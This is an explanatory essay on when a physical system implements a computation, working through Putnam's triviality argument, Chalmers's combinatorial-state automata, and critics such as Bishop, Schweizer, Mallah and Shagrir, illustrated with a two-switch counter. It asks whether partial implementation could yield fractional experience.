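# Graded and Partial Implementation of Computations and the Idea of Fractional Experience

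## What it means for a physical system to run a computation

Computationalism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that running a suitable computation is enough for having experiences. On this view, a brain feels pain because its neurons carry out a certain computation, and a computer that carried out the same computation would feel pain too. Philosophers call the relation between a physical system and the abstract computation it runs *implementation*. Implementation may not be all-or-nothing, since neurons misfire and computer chips round their numbers. If a system can run a computation badly, or only in part, computationalists have to work out whether the experience also comes in degrees. One possible answer is *fractional experience*, in which a system could have, for example, 0.3 of a pain, and that pain would feel exactly like a whole one.

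### A counter with two switches

A computation, as a mathematical object, consists of *states* and *transition rules*, which determine the next state. This definition doesn't refer to any physical system. For example, a counter might have four states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and rules that take 00 to 01, 01 to 10, 10 to 11, and 11 back to 00. In many computations the next state also depends on an input, but this counter takes none.

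Such a system can be built from two switches, each either up or down, that both receive an electric pulse once a second. The right switch changes position at every pulse. The left switch changes position only if the right one is up when the pulse arrives. If up stands for 1 and down for 0, and both switches start down, the pair goes through 00, 01, 10 and 11 and returns to 00 on the fourth pulse.

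A *mapping*, or interpretation, is a rule that assigns states of the computation to states of the physical system, such as "up stands for 1 and down for 0". It has to group many physical states together. A lever still counts as up if it is a degree higher or lower, or warm or cold. The labels are a convention. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (Ma and Kanai, 2026) illustrates this with a transistor. Engineers choose which voltages to call "1", but once they have chosen, the device determines whether a given voltage opens the gate. Likewise, relabelling the switches will not make the left one move when the right one is down.

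A *run* is one actual passage through a sequence of states. Starting from 00, two pulses produce the run 00, 01, 10, which uses only two of the four rules.

We can describe the counter as an abstract machine in two ways. A *finite-state automaton* (FSA) has a list of undivided states, so the counter's four states could simply be called A, B, C and D. A *combinatorial-state automaton* (CSA) has states made of separate components, each with its own rule. Here the components are the two digits. The right digit always changes, and the left digit changes when the right one is 1. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (written in 1993, published in 2012), the philosopher David Chalmers prefers CSAs for describing minds, because a system that implements one must have a matching part for each component, and the parts must affect one another in the right way. He also accepts that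 one object runs several computations at once. For example, the counter's right switch, taken alone, is a two-state machine that alternates between 0 and 1.

### The simple mapping account

The oldest modern account of when a physical system implements a computation comes from Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s, and philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives it two conditions. First, there must be a mapping from the system's physical states, or groups of them, to the states of the computation. Second, if the computation's rules lead from state A to state B, then whenever the system is in a physical state that maps to A, it must go into one that maps to B.

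The two switches pass easily, but the trouble is that so much else does too. The same encyclopedia entry gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If we map T and T+2 to 0, and T+1 and T+3 to 1, the rock has gone through 0, 1, 0, 1, as a two-state machine would. If we instead map the four temperatures to 00, 01, 10 and 11, the rock has counted from 0 to 3 in binary.

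The rock has no tendency to follow the rules from states it happens not to be in. If it were put at temperature T in the evening, for example, it would probably cool. Many philosophers therefore add a *counterfactual condition*, which requires that the system would also have followed the rules from states and inputs that did not occur. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, requires this for every transition in the machine's specification, including those that a particular run never reaches. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, include a similar clause in their definition so that nobody can read a computation off one recorded run after the fact. The switches meet the condition. They were never at 11 in the run 00, 01, 10, but if they had been, the next pulse would have taken them to 00.

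### Why so much hangs on implementation

A two-bit counter stands in for a *target computation*, the far larger computation whose implementation is supposed to produce some experience. Nobody supposes that the counter itself has any experience.

Computationalism grew out of functionalism, the view that a mental state's role in a larger system makes it the kind of state it is, whatever the system is made of. In *Implementation and Interpretation*, Williams (2023) distinguishes computationalism by its further claim that the brain's functional organisation is computational. The combination is usually called "computational functionalism". *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a survey of theories bearing on AI consciousness, calls it "probably the dominant view amongst computer scientists". *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) describes it as mainstream among philosophers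 of mind, though "certainly not the consensus", and gives it a stronger form, in which the right computation is necessary as well as sufficient for consciousness. Only sufficiency matters for fractional experience. In *Quantity of experience*, Bostrom (2006) assumes only that a powerful enough computer running a suitable program would in fact have experiences.

Chalmers argues that experience, unlike digestion, depends on a system's pattern of causes and effects, which a computation can specify. A metal machine that copied the causal pattern of a stomach would digest nothing, because digestion depends on particular chemicals. But if a brain's neurons were replaced one at a time with chips that respond to signals in the same way, he argues, the person could never notice a change, since noticing would require some difference in the brain's processing. Opponents such as John Searle tie consciousness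 to the specific biological powers of brains, so they think a perfect implementation might feel nothing. What follows concerns only what a computationalist should think.

For a computationalist, the conditions on implementation determine which systems have experiences. A computation is an abstract object and does not feel anything, so a pain arises only where a physical system implements the right one. If the conditions are too loose, even ordinary objects have minds. Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object runs every finite automaton, and Chalmers points out that a computationalist who accepted this would have to grant a rock a mind. Conditions that allow no errors would rule out minds altogether, because no brain or computer follows its rules without fail. Bostrom takes it as obvious that real computers implement programs although their components are imperfect. The right standard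 lies somewhere in between, but there is no agreement on where. *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience* (2024) lists the question among the open problems of the whole approach.

### Four ways of falling short

A system can fall short of perfectly implementing a computation in at least four ways. Distinguishing them helps, because a philosopher who thinks one of them reduces experience may have no reason to think the others do.

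Suppose the switches are unreliable, so that each has an independent 95% chance of following its rule at each pulse and otherwise does the opposite. Both switches then act correctly at about 90% of pulses, and the counter completes a full cycle of four pulses without error about two times in three. An error-free cycle is the awkward case, because the switches go through 00, 01, 10, 11 and back to 00 exactly as reliable switches would, and an observer who watched only that cycle would find no fault. It differs from a cycle of reliable switches only in how likely it was to go wrong.

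**Missing or inert parts.** If the left switch jams in the down position, the counter fails over a full cycle, going 00, 01, 00, 01. But in a run of one pulse, from 00 to 01, the left switch would have stayed down anyway. The jam changes nothing that happens during that run, only what would have happened next or from another starting point. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes the philosopher Colin Klein's statement of the difficulty, which is that computation depends on what could have happened, while consciousness presumably depends only on what does happen. Someone who shares that intuition will find it hard to believe that jamming a switch that wouldn't have moved anyway could change what a system feels.

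**An approximate match.** Suppose the counter is rewired so that the left switch moves only a quarter of a second after the right one drops. Observed once a second, it still follows its rules exactly. Observed ten times a second, it goes from 01 to 00 and then to 10, and from 11 to 10 before it reaches 00. These departures aren't random, since they are the same on every cycle. Whether they appear at all depends on the *grain* of the description, which is how finely one divides the system's parts, states and moments. In *Computation in Context*, Curtis-Trudel introduces the simple mapping account as the idea that physical transitions "approximately mirror" the formal ones, but his formal statement of it uses "whenever", which leaves no room for approximation. So the account by itself doesn't help decide how close the match must be.

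**A contrived mapping.** Some counters use a Gray code, an order in which only one switch moves at a time: 00, 01, 11, 10. If the switches follow this order, one can still recover the original counter by swapping the labels 10 and 11. As an FSA this is a perfect implementation, and it also meets the counterfactual condition. As a CSA it is odd. The left digit is still the position of the left switch, but the right digit now corresponds to whether the two switches differ, and no single part of the machine holds it. The warming rock needs a much more contrived mapping. Ma and Kanai discuss an example from Lerchner (2026), in which a single voltage trace can be read as Beethoven's Fifth or as stock-market prices, depending on the labels. Chalmers doubts that any objective line between natural and unnatural groupings of physical states could exclude such mappings.

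The table gives the next switch positions for three of the faulty counters. It omits the slow counter because, when observed once per second, that counter behaves the same as the working one.

| Switches now | Sound counter | Unreliable switches | Left switch jammed down | Gray-code wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 01 | 01, about 90% of the time | 01 | 01 |
| 01 | 10 | 10, about 90% of the time | 00 | 11 |
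| 10 | 11 | 11, about 90% of the time | cannot occur | 00 |
| 11 | 00 | 00, about 90% of the time | cannot occur | 10 |

The simple mapping account doesn't provide a single *degree of implementation*, a number for how well each of these systems runs the target computation. The natural measure differs from case to case, and the account gives no way to convert one into another. For the unreliable switches, it is a probability. For the jammed counter, it might be the share of the rules that survive, which is one in four. For the slow counter, it is the share of time spent in the wrong state, which is one eighth. For the Gray code, it seems to be the complexity of the mapping, which is a property of the interpretation as much as of the switches.

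### What "less experience" could mean

If such a fault does reduce a system's experience, "less experience" could still mean three things. Take a person with a headache who is also listening to music.

The headache might become *fainter*, so that it hurts less and the person can tell. Or the experience might lose some of its *contents*, as when the person stops hearing the music but the headache stays as bad as before. This is partial content, and the experience that remains is fully there. Both changes alter what it is like to be this person.

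The remaining possibility is a smaller *quantity* of an unchanged experience. If two people have exactly the same headache and one takes a pill that works, the total quantity of headache halves, though the other person feels no better. Quantity adds up across subjects, like the volumes of two cups of water, whereas the strength of a pain behaves more like their temperature. Fractional experience is the claim that quantity can also take values that are not whole numbers, so that one system could have 0.3 of the headache, equal in strength, content and duration to a full one. Bostrom argues that some computers with unreliable parts would produce fractional quantities of experience. The subjects having these experiences could not tell, because the headache would feel the same.

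The idea matters mostly for moral reasons. If pain is bad, the amount of it matters, and anyone who adds up welfare needs to know what to count. Bostrom asks whether it would be wrong to copy a brain that is in severe pain. There is a strong reason not to if the copy adds pain, but there seems to be no objection if it doesn't. Fractional experience raises the same question at a finer scale. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda Draft 3*, a list of open problems for philosophers who study how to do the most good, includes the related question of whether pains of a fixed intensity could differ in their degree of consciousness. Suppose that one could relieve either 200 subjects on sound hardware or 500 on bad hardware, all in the same pain. If every subject counts as one, someone who wants to reduce total suffering should help the 500. But if each run on the bad hardware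 produces only 0.3 of a pain, the 500 subjects have 150 pains between them, and that person should help the 200.

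## The argument that every object runs every computation

Comparing 200 pains on sound hardware with 500 on bad hardware makes sense only if there is a fact about which computations the hardware runs. Some philosophers deny that there is such a fact, and conclude that computation cannot produce experience. They rely on a *triviality argument*, an argument that almost any object implements almost any computation under some mapping. The best known is Hilary Putnam's. Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, credit Putnam with doing more than any other philosopher to establish computationalism, which he then rejected in his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*.

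### Putnam's proof

Putnam claims that every ordinary open system implements every inputless FSA. An open system is one that its surroundings can affect, as light and gravity affect a rock. An inputless FSA, like the two-bit counter, receives no input while it runs.

Putnam's proof, as Chalmers sets it out, depends mainly on the premise that an open system never repeats its total state, meaning its physical makeup in perfect detail. Putnam argues that every such system is exposed to radiation and gravity from some natural clock, so something about it is always changing. Chalmers notes that signals from several sources might cancel out, but he accepts the premise because a theorem that covered only non-repeating systems would still be strong.

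We can divide the period from 12:00 to 12:07 in a rock's history into seven one-minute intervals. Let s1 be the set of all total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the set for the second, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, the sets don't overlap, and the rock moves through them in order.

Putnam picks an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, so over seven minutes it should go through the sequence ABABABA. He defines two physical states of the rock as *disjunctions*, or either-or combinations. The rock is in state a if it is in s1, s3, s5 or s7, and in state b if it is in s2, s4 or s6. If we map a to A and b to B, the rock goes through the required sequence.

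Putnam also wants to show that being in state a causes the rock to go into state b. He imagines a being with unlimited mathematical ability who knows that the rock is in state a at a certain moment and knows the outside influences on it from then on. This being could calculate that the rock would go into state b.

The same method works for any other inputless automaton. The table shows it applied to three of the counters, assuming each receives one pulse a minute.

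| Minute starting | Rock's states | Sound counter | Left switch jammed down | Gray-code wiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | s1 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 12:01 | s2 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 12:02 | s3 | 10 | 00 | 11 |
| 12:03 | s4 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| 12:04 | s5 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 12:05 | s6 | 01 | 01 | 01 |
| 12:06 | s7 | 10 | 00 | 11 |

To make the rock a sound counter, we map "s1 or s5" to 00, "s2 or s6" to 01, "s3 or s7" to 10, and s4 to 11. A longer computation needs more intervals. The two switches are an open system too. If we disconnect them from their power supply and leave them on a bench, both down, their atoms will still go through seven sets of states that don't overlap, so by Putnam's reasoning the disconnected counter is still counting.

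Chalmers thinks that critics who complain that Putnam's physical states change with time have misread the proof. Each of these states is a fixed set of total states, and Putnam uses time only to pick out the set's members. Chalmers also doesn't object that "s1 or s5" is an unnatural state, because he has doubts about distinguishing natural states from unnatural ones.

Putnam does establish that for any non-repeating object and any single run of an automaton (which Chalmers calls a *trace*), some mapping matches the two. This result is much weaker than the theorem. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:03, the rock would have gone into total states outside the seven sets, which the mapping doesn't cover. Working switches would have gone from 10 to 11 with or without the cloud. Putnam's calculating being can predict the rock's next state only because it already knows the outside influences during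 the next minute, and Chalmers argues that this is little better than being told the next state. The mapping also leaves out rules that the run doesn't use. For example, if we stop the rock's run at 12:03, after 00, 01 and 10, nothing in the rock corresponds to 11.

So the rock fails the counterfactual condition. Putnam anticipated this objection and replied that claims about what would have happened depend on how similar possible worlds are, which is a vaguer notion than the one those claims are meant to explain. Chalmers answers that he needs no such comparison. He requires only that, as a matter of law, the system moves to the second state whenever it is in the first, however it got there. He grants that an object slightly more complex than the one Putnam describes would pass this test for inputless automata, so he bases his defence of computationalism on combinatorial-state automata (CSAs).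 A defender of the triviality argument still has to give some reason to think that matching a single run is enough for experience.

### Bishop's reductio

Bishop (2002) thinks that passing through the right sequence of states is enough to implement a computation. *Counterfactuals cannot count* replaces the rock with a machine that counts upwards, like a car's milometer. Suppose an automaton goes through the states q1, q2, q3, q1, q2, q3 while the machine counts from 1 to 6. We can map q1 to "1 or 4", q2 to "2 or 5" and q3 to "3 or 6". The machine moves reliably from each number to the next, so its sequence doesn't depend on chance conditions such as the weather.

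Minds take in information, so Bishop also has to deal with inputs. Putnam had extended his theorem to automata with inputs and outputs, provided that the physical object has matching ones. A rock might carry them as marks on its surface. Putnam concluded that any object with the right inputs and outputs would then count as having the right internal organisation, so functionalism would collapse into behaviourism, the view that having a mind is just a matter of producing the right behaviour.

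Bishop fixes the inputs in advance. He uses Alan Turing's example of a wheel that clicks round by a third of a turn every second unless someone applies a brake. If we don't know when the brake will be on, the wheel's possible paths branch every second. Once we have a list of when the brake is on and off, only one path is left, and we can match a milometer's successive readings to it.

He then supposes that a robot has a series of experiences between being switched on and switched off, purely because its computer is running a certain program. Its sensors supply a fixed sequence of inputs during that time, so the computer goes through a fixed sequence of states. We can map those states onto the successive readings of a milometer, or onto the states of any open system. Bishop argues that if running the program is enough to give the robot its experiences, then the milometer and every other open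 system have them too. This would be a form of panpsychism, the view that consciousness is everywhere in nature. Bishop finds this absurd and so rejects computationalism.

A computationalist could accept the conclusion, but then every rock would have the robot's pleasures and pains at once, and it would be hard to say what anyone should do about them. Most would rather deny that the milometer runs the program. One good reason is that somebody has to work out the robot's states before writing down the mapping. The milometer supplies only a series of distinct states in a fixed order, and the same series would match a robot in agony or a robot playing chess. However, this objection doesn't quite answer Bishop's point, because he claims only that the milometer has whatever computational properties the robot had during that period, not that it is useful. The robot also had abilities it never used,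 such as responding to a different scene, and the reductio depends on Bishop's separate argument that these cannot affect what the robot felt.

### Searle's wall and the observer

John Searle reached a similar conclusion in 1990 with a much simpler argument. He claimed that the molecules in his wall could be interpreted as running WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. Schweizer (2019), in *Computation in Physical Systems: a Normative Mapping Account*, notes that Searle did not defend the claim further, and that Jack Copeland later proved a version of it but then rejected the simple mapping account that the proof assumes.

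More importantly, Searle holds that computation is relative to an observer. Nothing in the physics of a chip makes a particular voltage a 1, so on his view a system computes only in relation to someone who treats its states as symbols. A headache, by contrast, hurts whether or not anyone is interpreting the brain. If computation needs an interpreter and experience doesn't, then computation can't produce experience. This argument doesn't depend on Putnam's theorem, and it would still apply if each object had only a few interpretations.

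Bishop and Nasuto support this argument with an electronic gate that outputs 5 volts only when both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The gate computes AND if 5 volts means "true" and OR if 0 volts means "true". Schweizer argues in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time* that two such interpretations are enough to show that there is no objective fact about which computation the gate performs.

That seems too quick, because the gate might perform both functions, just as one object can be both a table and a fire hazard. Both descriptions also refer to the same physical behaviour, with the labels swapped. Bishop and Nasuto accept that the number of functions one can consistently assign to a system falls as its logic becomes more complex. So the gate shows that we choose the names of its states. Extending the argument to Searle's wall requires mappings as unrestricted as Putnam's.

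The most prominent recent version of the observer argument is about AI. In *The Abstraction Fallacy*, Lerchner (2026) argues that symbolic computation is a description that depends on a "mapmaker", a conscious agent who divides continuous physical processes into a finite set of meaningful states. Computation would then presuppose experience and couldn't be its source. Lerchner distinguishes simulating a process from instantiating it, and says that manipulating symbols can only simulate experience. As Bishop and Nasuto explain his argument, giving the program a robot body doesn't change this, because the robot's sensors turn light and pressure into numbers on a scale that someone else has calibrated, and the program only handles the numbers. He allows that an artificial system could be conscious because of its physical constitution, but never because of its program. Lerchner works at Google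 DeepMind, but PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that he explicitly says the findings don't represent his employer's views.

Ryota Kanai replies with the slogan "A map needs a mapmaker. A mechanism does not." As with the transistor, we choose only the labels, and Kanai thinks the causal organisation beneath them is what matters for consciousness. Bishop and Nasuto answer that "the right causal organisation" describes a type of system, that types are abstract, and that someone still has to decide which systems belong to the type. But the same objection applies to their own proposal, which ties consciousness to living, self-maintaining processes, because "self-maintaining" also describes a type. If a cell can maintain itself without anyone classifying it, it isn't clear why a circuit can't have a causal organisation without anyone classifying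 it.

Other critics question what would follow even if Lerchner were right. Ron Chrisley, whose argument Bishop and Nasuto also report, points out that something can be an essential part of a sufficient combination without being sufficient by itself. For example, driving a McLaren isn't enough to win a Grand Prix, but it may be an essential part of one winning combination. Similarly, computation together with something else might produce a conscious machine. *From cacophony to hierarchy* points out that whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what is being simulated. A simulated calculator does calculate. If consciousness is a kind of information processing, a simulated mind would be a real mind, so comparing minds to other simulated things can't settle the question without assuming an answer.

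### Schweizer's acceptance of the loose relation

Most computationalists respond to Putnam by adding conditions to the simple mapping account. Paul Schweizer, a philosopher at Edinburgh, thinks the account is right as it stands and the added conditions don't work.

Schweizer argues against a causal condition using the example of a person who carries out a computation with pencil and paper. Each line follows from the one before according to the rules, but no line causes the next. We accept the working as a computation because the steps are correct, without knowing anything about the processes in the person's brain. Similarly, Schweizer says he can mark a logic exam without considering the student's biology.

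Schweizer objects that no physical device fully meets the counterfactual condition. An abstract adding machine can add numbers of any length, but every real one runs out of storage or time. A six-digit pocket calculator can't add a million to a million, yet we still say that it adds. Schweizer sees no principled way to decide how many sums a device must be able to do beyond those it is given, and says that a single run on a single input is the minimal case of implementation.

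This point is strong for machines with unlimited memory but much weaker for an FSA. The two-bit counter has four rules, and a device either would follow all four or would not. A computationalist who thinks minds are finite machines can therefore require every rule, as Chalmers does, without choosing an arbitrary cut-off.

The possibility of error is a harder problem, because it affects finite machines too. Schweizer imagines a device that gives the right answer to 50,000 additions and then, because of a hidden fault, gets some larger ones wrong. We could describe it as adding badly or as perfectly computing the slightly odd function that matches its behaviour. The physical facts are the same under either description, since a faulty machine obeys the laws of nature as strictly as a sound one. For Schweizer, calling the machine faulty means judging it by a standard that people bring to it.

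He still thinks computers and stones differ in an important way, namely in their usefulness. We can read an answer off a computer that we didn't already know, but to map a computation onto a stone we have to know every step beforehand. He compares Putnam's endless mappings to the endless ways of numbering the molecules in a region of air, which exist in a mathematical sense and trouble nobody. The mappings would be a problem only for someone who believes that running the right computation is enough for having a mind, and he gives up that belief. If someone objects that a bucket of water runs the same computation as a brain, his answer is "Yes, and so what?" He keeps a weaker computational theory of mind, in which computation helps scientists explain and predict what brains do, but having a mind also requires rich interaction with the world.

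### Why there would be no fractions

On any of these views, partial implementation gives no basis for fractional experience. Suppose the unreliable switches make one mistake and go 00, 01, 11, 00 when they should have gone 00, 01, 10, 11. Someone who believes in degrees of implementation might count this run as three quarters of an implementation, or less. But the switches' total state is different at every step, even when their positions are the same. We can therefore map the four total states, in order, to 00, 01, 10 and 11, which makes the run a flawless run of the sound counter, or to 00, 01, 00 and 01, which makes it a flawless run of the jammed one. If every mapping is allowed, every run matches every computation perfectly, and the three quarters measured only how well the switches fit the mapping we had in mind.

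The triviality argument applies to whole experiences as well as fractional ones. A philosopher who thinks that 500 subjects on bad hardware have 500 full pains can't use it against someone who thinks that they have 150 in total, because it also implies either that the 200 pains on the sound hardware don't exist or that every stone has them too.

Schweizer differs a little in saying that physical devices satisfy their formal rules "only as a matter of degree", but these are not the kind of degrees that fractional experience would need. He imagines Searle answering questions in Chinese from a rule book, flipping a coin before each step and following the rule only if it lands heads. Schweizer says that if every flip lands heads, Searle has implemented the program, however unlikely that was, so the chance of failure doesn't make a successful run any less of an implementation. When a device does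 fall short, it falls short of a blueprint that somebody chose, and someone with a different purpose could choose another. Two engineers might therefore reasonably rate the same calculator differently, but the amount of pain in a system can't depend on who is rating it.

Bishop and Nasuto also reject degrees in the physical property that they think consciousness requires. They follow the biologist Robert Rosen in describing living things as closed networks, in which the activity of the whole produces and repairs each part. They cite a proof by Rosen's student Aloisius Louie that a system either has this closure or lacks it, and conclude that a machine could not approach consciousness by gradually adding components. A more detailed simulation of a brain would then be no closer to having experiences than a crude one. But the proof is about a formal property of networks, and the claim that consciousness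 depends on that property needs separate support. A critic of computationalism could instead tie experience to a physical process that comes in degrees. The question of fractional experience would then arise even if experience didn't depend on computation.

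## Implementation as a yes-or-no matter in Chalmers's causal account

Chalmers defends computationalism against Putnam with a stricter definition of implementation that requires a system's causes and effects to match the computation's rules. He holds that whether they match is an objective question. He reached the definition in stages, tightening the conditions whenever he found that some simple object could still meet them.

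### Clocks and dials

Putnam's rock doesn't satisfy what Chalmers calls *strong conditionals*, which hold as a matter of law and cover what a system would do from every state, visited or not. Chalmers compares them to the law of gravity. If bodies attracted each other only between 12:00 and 12:07 today, because of unusual conditions, we wouldn't call the attraction a law.

He then shows that very simple objects can satisfy strong conditionals. A *clock*, in his sense, is any part of a system that reliably goes through a series of distinct states, whatever happens around it. A *dial* is any part with many possible positions that stays where someone puts it, such as a mark on a rock. He proves that every system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless FSA.

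Suppose the left switch of the two-bit counter has rusted in place. The pair then alternates either between 00 and 01 or between 10 and 11, and no single run visits all four states. We can map these states to a clock that counts minutes and a dial with two positions. For dial position 1, we map the odd minutes to 00 and the even minutes to 01. For dial position 2, we map the odd minutes to 10 and the even minutes to 11. If the dial is in position 1, the system goes 00, 01, 00, 01, and if it had been in position 2, the system would have gone 10, 11, 10, 11. Every rule therefore has a reliable physical counterpart, including the rules that the actual run doesn't use. The working counter doesn't need the dial, because its one run visits every state. The last minute of the run is a small problem because nothing follows it, so Chalmers assumes that the clock has infinitely many states, as he thinks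 most continuous systems probably do.

Chalmers concludes that a finite-state automaton (FSA) without inputs is the wrong kind of machine for describing a mind. Its states form a single line that ends in a loop, or a few such lines, whereas a person would have thought and acted differently if the world had gone differently. He says a videotape of a person's life could go through the same sequence of states without being a cognitive system.

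Adding inputs makes the paths branch, and a clock that ignores its inputs can't follow them. Chalmers shows that an *input memory* can. This is a part that goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs, for example by keeping a separate mark for each input. He compares a machine that outputs zero for any number with one that works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. If we add an input memory and a dial to the first machine, it implements the second, because the record of past inputs determines which state the prime-tester would be in, and we can map the record to that state. By the same reasoning, two people who behaved alike would have the same mental life as long as each carried a video camera and a dial. Chalmers finds this troubling and attributes the problem to the fact that an FSA's states have no parts.

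### Separate parts for separate components

He therefore turns to the combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), in which each component has a finite number of possible values and its next value can depend on all the components and on any inputs. A physical system implements a CSA if:

1. we can divide its internal state into parts, each in its own region of space, with one part for each component;
2. there is a mapping from the states of each part to the values of its component; and
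3. for every transition in the CSA's specification, being in a state that maps to the start of the transition reliably causes the system to go into a state that maps to the end.

Inputs and outputs need similar mappings. The two-bit counter has none, so its two switches have to satisfy only four conditionals:

- If both switches are down when the pulse arrives, this reliably causes the left one to be down and the right one up.
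- If the left switch is down and the right one up, this reliably causes the left one to be up and the right one down.
- If the left switch is up and the right one down, this reliably causes both to be up.
- If both switches are up, this reliably causes both to be down.

A component often depends on only a few others, and Chalmers then lets us state the conditionals for each component separately. For the counter, these conditionals are the two rules by which the switches were built.

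Without the requirement of separate regions, Chalmers shows, any object that implemented the counter as an FSA would also implement it as a CSA, because we could define "the left digit is 1" as whatever collection of the object's total states made that true. The two switches have four joint positions, each of which could lead to any of the four, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible ways for the pair to respond to a pulse. Six of these visit all four positions in a loop, and with freely chosen labels all six implement the counter as an FSA. If each digit has to be the position of one switch, four of the six still implement the counter, all except the Gray-code order and its reverse.

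The conditions are much harder to meet for larger machines. Chalmers considers a CSA with 1,000 components, each with ten possible values. It has 10^1000 states, and each must lead to one particular successor out of 10^1000 possibilities. He estimates that an arbitrary set of physical states would satisfy these constraints with a probability of less than one in (10^1000)^(10^1000), which is a one followed by 10^1003 zeros. The same calculation for the counter gives one in 256.

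This estimate applies to someone who chooses the groups of physical states before checking whether they follow the rules. A defender of the triviality argument chooses the groups afterwards, to fit what the object does. With the switches, choosing the labels afterwards improves the odds only from one in 256 to four in 256. But an ordinary object has vastly more physical states than the computation has formal ones, and the estimate doesn't allow for the many more ways to group them. Matthias Scheutz argued in 2001 that without restrictions on grouping, simple finite systems can be seen to implement complex infinite computations. Chalmers admits that nobody can prove that ordinary objects don't implement every computation, since every proton might have an infinitely rich internal structure, though he thinks that anyone who believed this would need a remarkably strong argument.

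Chalmers also found a loophole in his own definition. In a machine with three parts, each part could copy the complete state of all three, along with the latest input, at every step. Each part would then hold a record of everything that has happened, from which we could read off whatever value its component of the computation's state should have. But each part would triple in size at every step, so after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger. A copy of a brain that worked this way would outgrow the known universe within the number of steps a brain takes in a fraction of a second. Chalmers is confident that no such system will ever exist, but he still thinks it shouldn't count as an implementation. He suggests requiring a uniform causal mechanism behind each transition and leaves the details for later work.

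### Brown's objection and Mallah's weighing scale

Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, argues that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations very similar to those Chalmers introduced CSAs to avoid. The two-bit counter is a CSA of this kind. So is the automaton that Chalmers proposed for the mind of someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, and who seems to have no inputs. If Brown is right, that proposal fails. But Chalmers also answers that such a person does have inputs if we count signals that reach the visual cortex, which may never arrive but would change the person's state if they did. So Brown's objection looks like a reason to include inputs in any target computation, and it doesn't threaten the whole account.

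Brown also objects that a CSA can perform any computation in a single step, because the definition sets no limit on how complicated a component's rule can be. Jacques Mallah's *Structure and Dynamics in Implementation of Computations* shows how this lets an everyday object count as implementing a computation.

We can represent an eight-digit binary number with a weighing scale and eight weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 128 grams, each with its own spot on the pan. Each weight's presence or absence stands for one digit. Every combination has a different total, so the pointer's position shows exactly which weights are on the pan. If we map that position to "prime" when the digits spell a prime number and to "not prime" otherwise, the scale gives the right answer for every combination. The digits also occupy separate regions of space. We can also choose how to label each digit. If the absence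 of a weight means 1 for the 16-gram and 1-gram weights and 0 for the rest, an empty pan stands for 00010001, or seventeen, and the empty scale would "compute" that seventeen is prime. Mallah considers this clearly false. The testing for primes was actually done in sorting the pointer's positions into two groups.

Mallah concludes that separate regions are not enough, and that a definition of computation shouldn't depend on space in any case. He replaces the spatial condition with two rules about information:

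- The physical state that stands for a component's present value must not reveal the earlier values of the components that determined it, except for what the present value reveals by itself. The scale breaks this rule. The answer "prime" leaves 54 possible numbers below 256, but the pointer's exact position leaves only one.
- The physical state that stands for one component must not reveal the present values of the others. This rules out treating a single quantity as a long list of digits. It also rules out the Gray-code counter, because we have to look at both switches to read the right digit, and this tells us the left digit too.

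A clock and dial break both rules because every component would depend on the same clock and dial. The working switches satisfy both. The right switch's position does show where it was before the last pulse, but so does the digit.

Taken strictly, Mallah's rules would also exclude many real machines. Suppose the left lever sits half a degree lower when it has just moved than when it has stayed put. You could then tell from its exact angle whether the right switch was up before the pulse, which you couldn't tell from the left digit alone. Mallah discusses a pointer with this kind of slight "fine structure". He divides its positions into non-overlapping ranges, treats each range as a single value, and tests for independence using only the ranges. The left lever passes this test because all the angles that count as up form one range. The scale still fails because prime numbers are scattered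 among the others. Its pointer would need more than a hundred ranges, and you could still work out nearly every weight from the range. Mallah's definition therefore tolerates small departures from independence, but a machine that passes because of this tolerance counts as a complete implementation.

Mallah admits that the second rule is too strict in another way. On a grid of lamps with only one lit, the row and the column of the lit lamp both depend on every lamp, yet they are plainly separate facts. He adds an exception for such cases. Chalmers worries that his own spatial condition may also be too strict, because computers with virtual memory store the same item in different places at different times, and he doesn't want to conclude that they aren't running their programs.

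### Two complete computations in one circuit

Chalmers accepts that one object can implement several computations, but the philosopher Oron Shagrir argues that this causes more trouble than Chalmers thinks. Shagrir describes a gate that outputs more than 5 volts if both inputs are above 5 volts, less than 2.5 volts if both are below 2.5, and between 2.5 and 5 volts in all other cases. We can read this gate as AND or as OR by changing only the threshold, and the higher voltage means 1 on both readings. The electronic gate that Bishop and Nasuto describe, by contrast, changes from AND to OR if we swap the labels for high and low voltage.

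| Inputs | Output | If 1 means above 5 volts | If 1 means above 2.5 volts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both above 5 volts | Above 5 volts | 1, 1 gives 1 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| One above 5, one below 2.5 | 2.5 to 5 volts | 1, 0 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| Both between 2.5 and 5 | 2.5 to 5 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |
| Both below 2.5 volts | Below 2.5 volts | 0, 0 gives 0 | 0, 0 gives 0 |

The middle column is AND and the last column is OR. Both describe the gate's output for every input, so both meet Chalmers's conditions. Shagrir describes other gates with three voltage levels, including one that is an AND gate at either threshold. If we alternate this gate with the AND/OR gate in a series of four, the circuit performs four ANDs at one threshold, and AND, OR, AND, OR at the other. With enough such gates, he argues, engineers could build a machine that ran two equally complex automata at once,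 using the same voltages in the same parts. If each automaton were enough for a mind, the machine would have two minds. It could even run the same automaton twice in different states, so that one mind saw a red wall and the other a blue one. He concedes he has no proof that this would work for automata as complex as minds.
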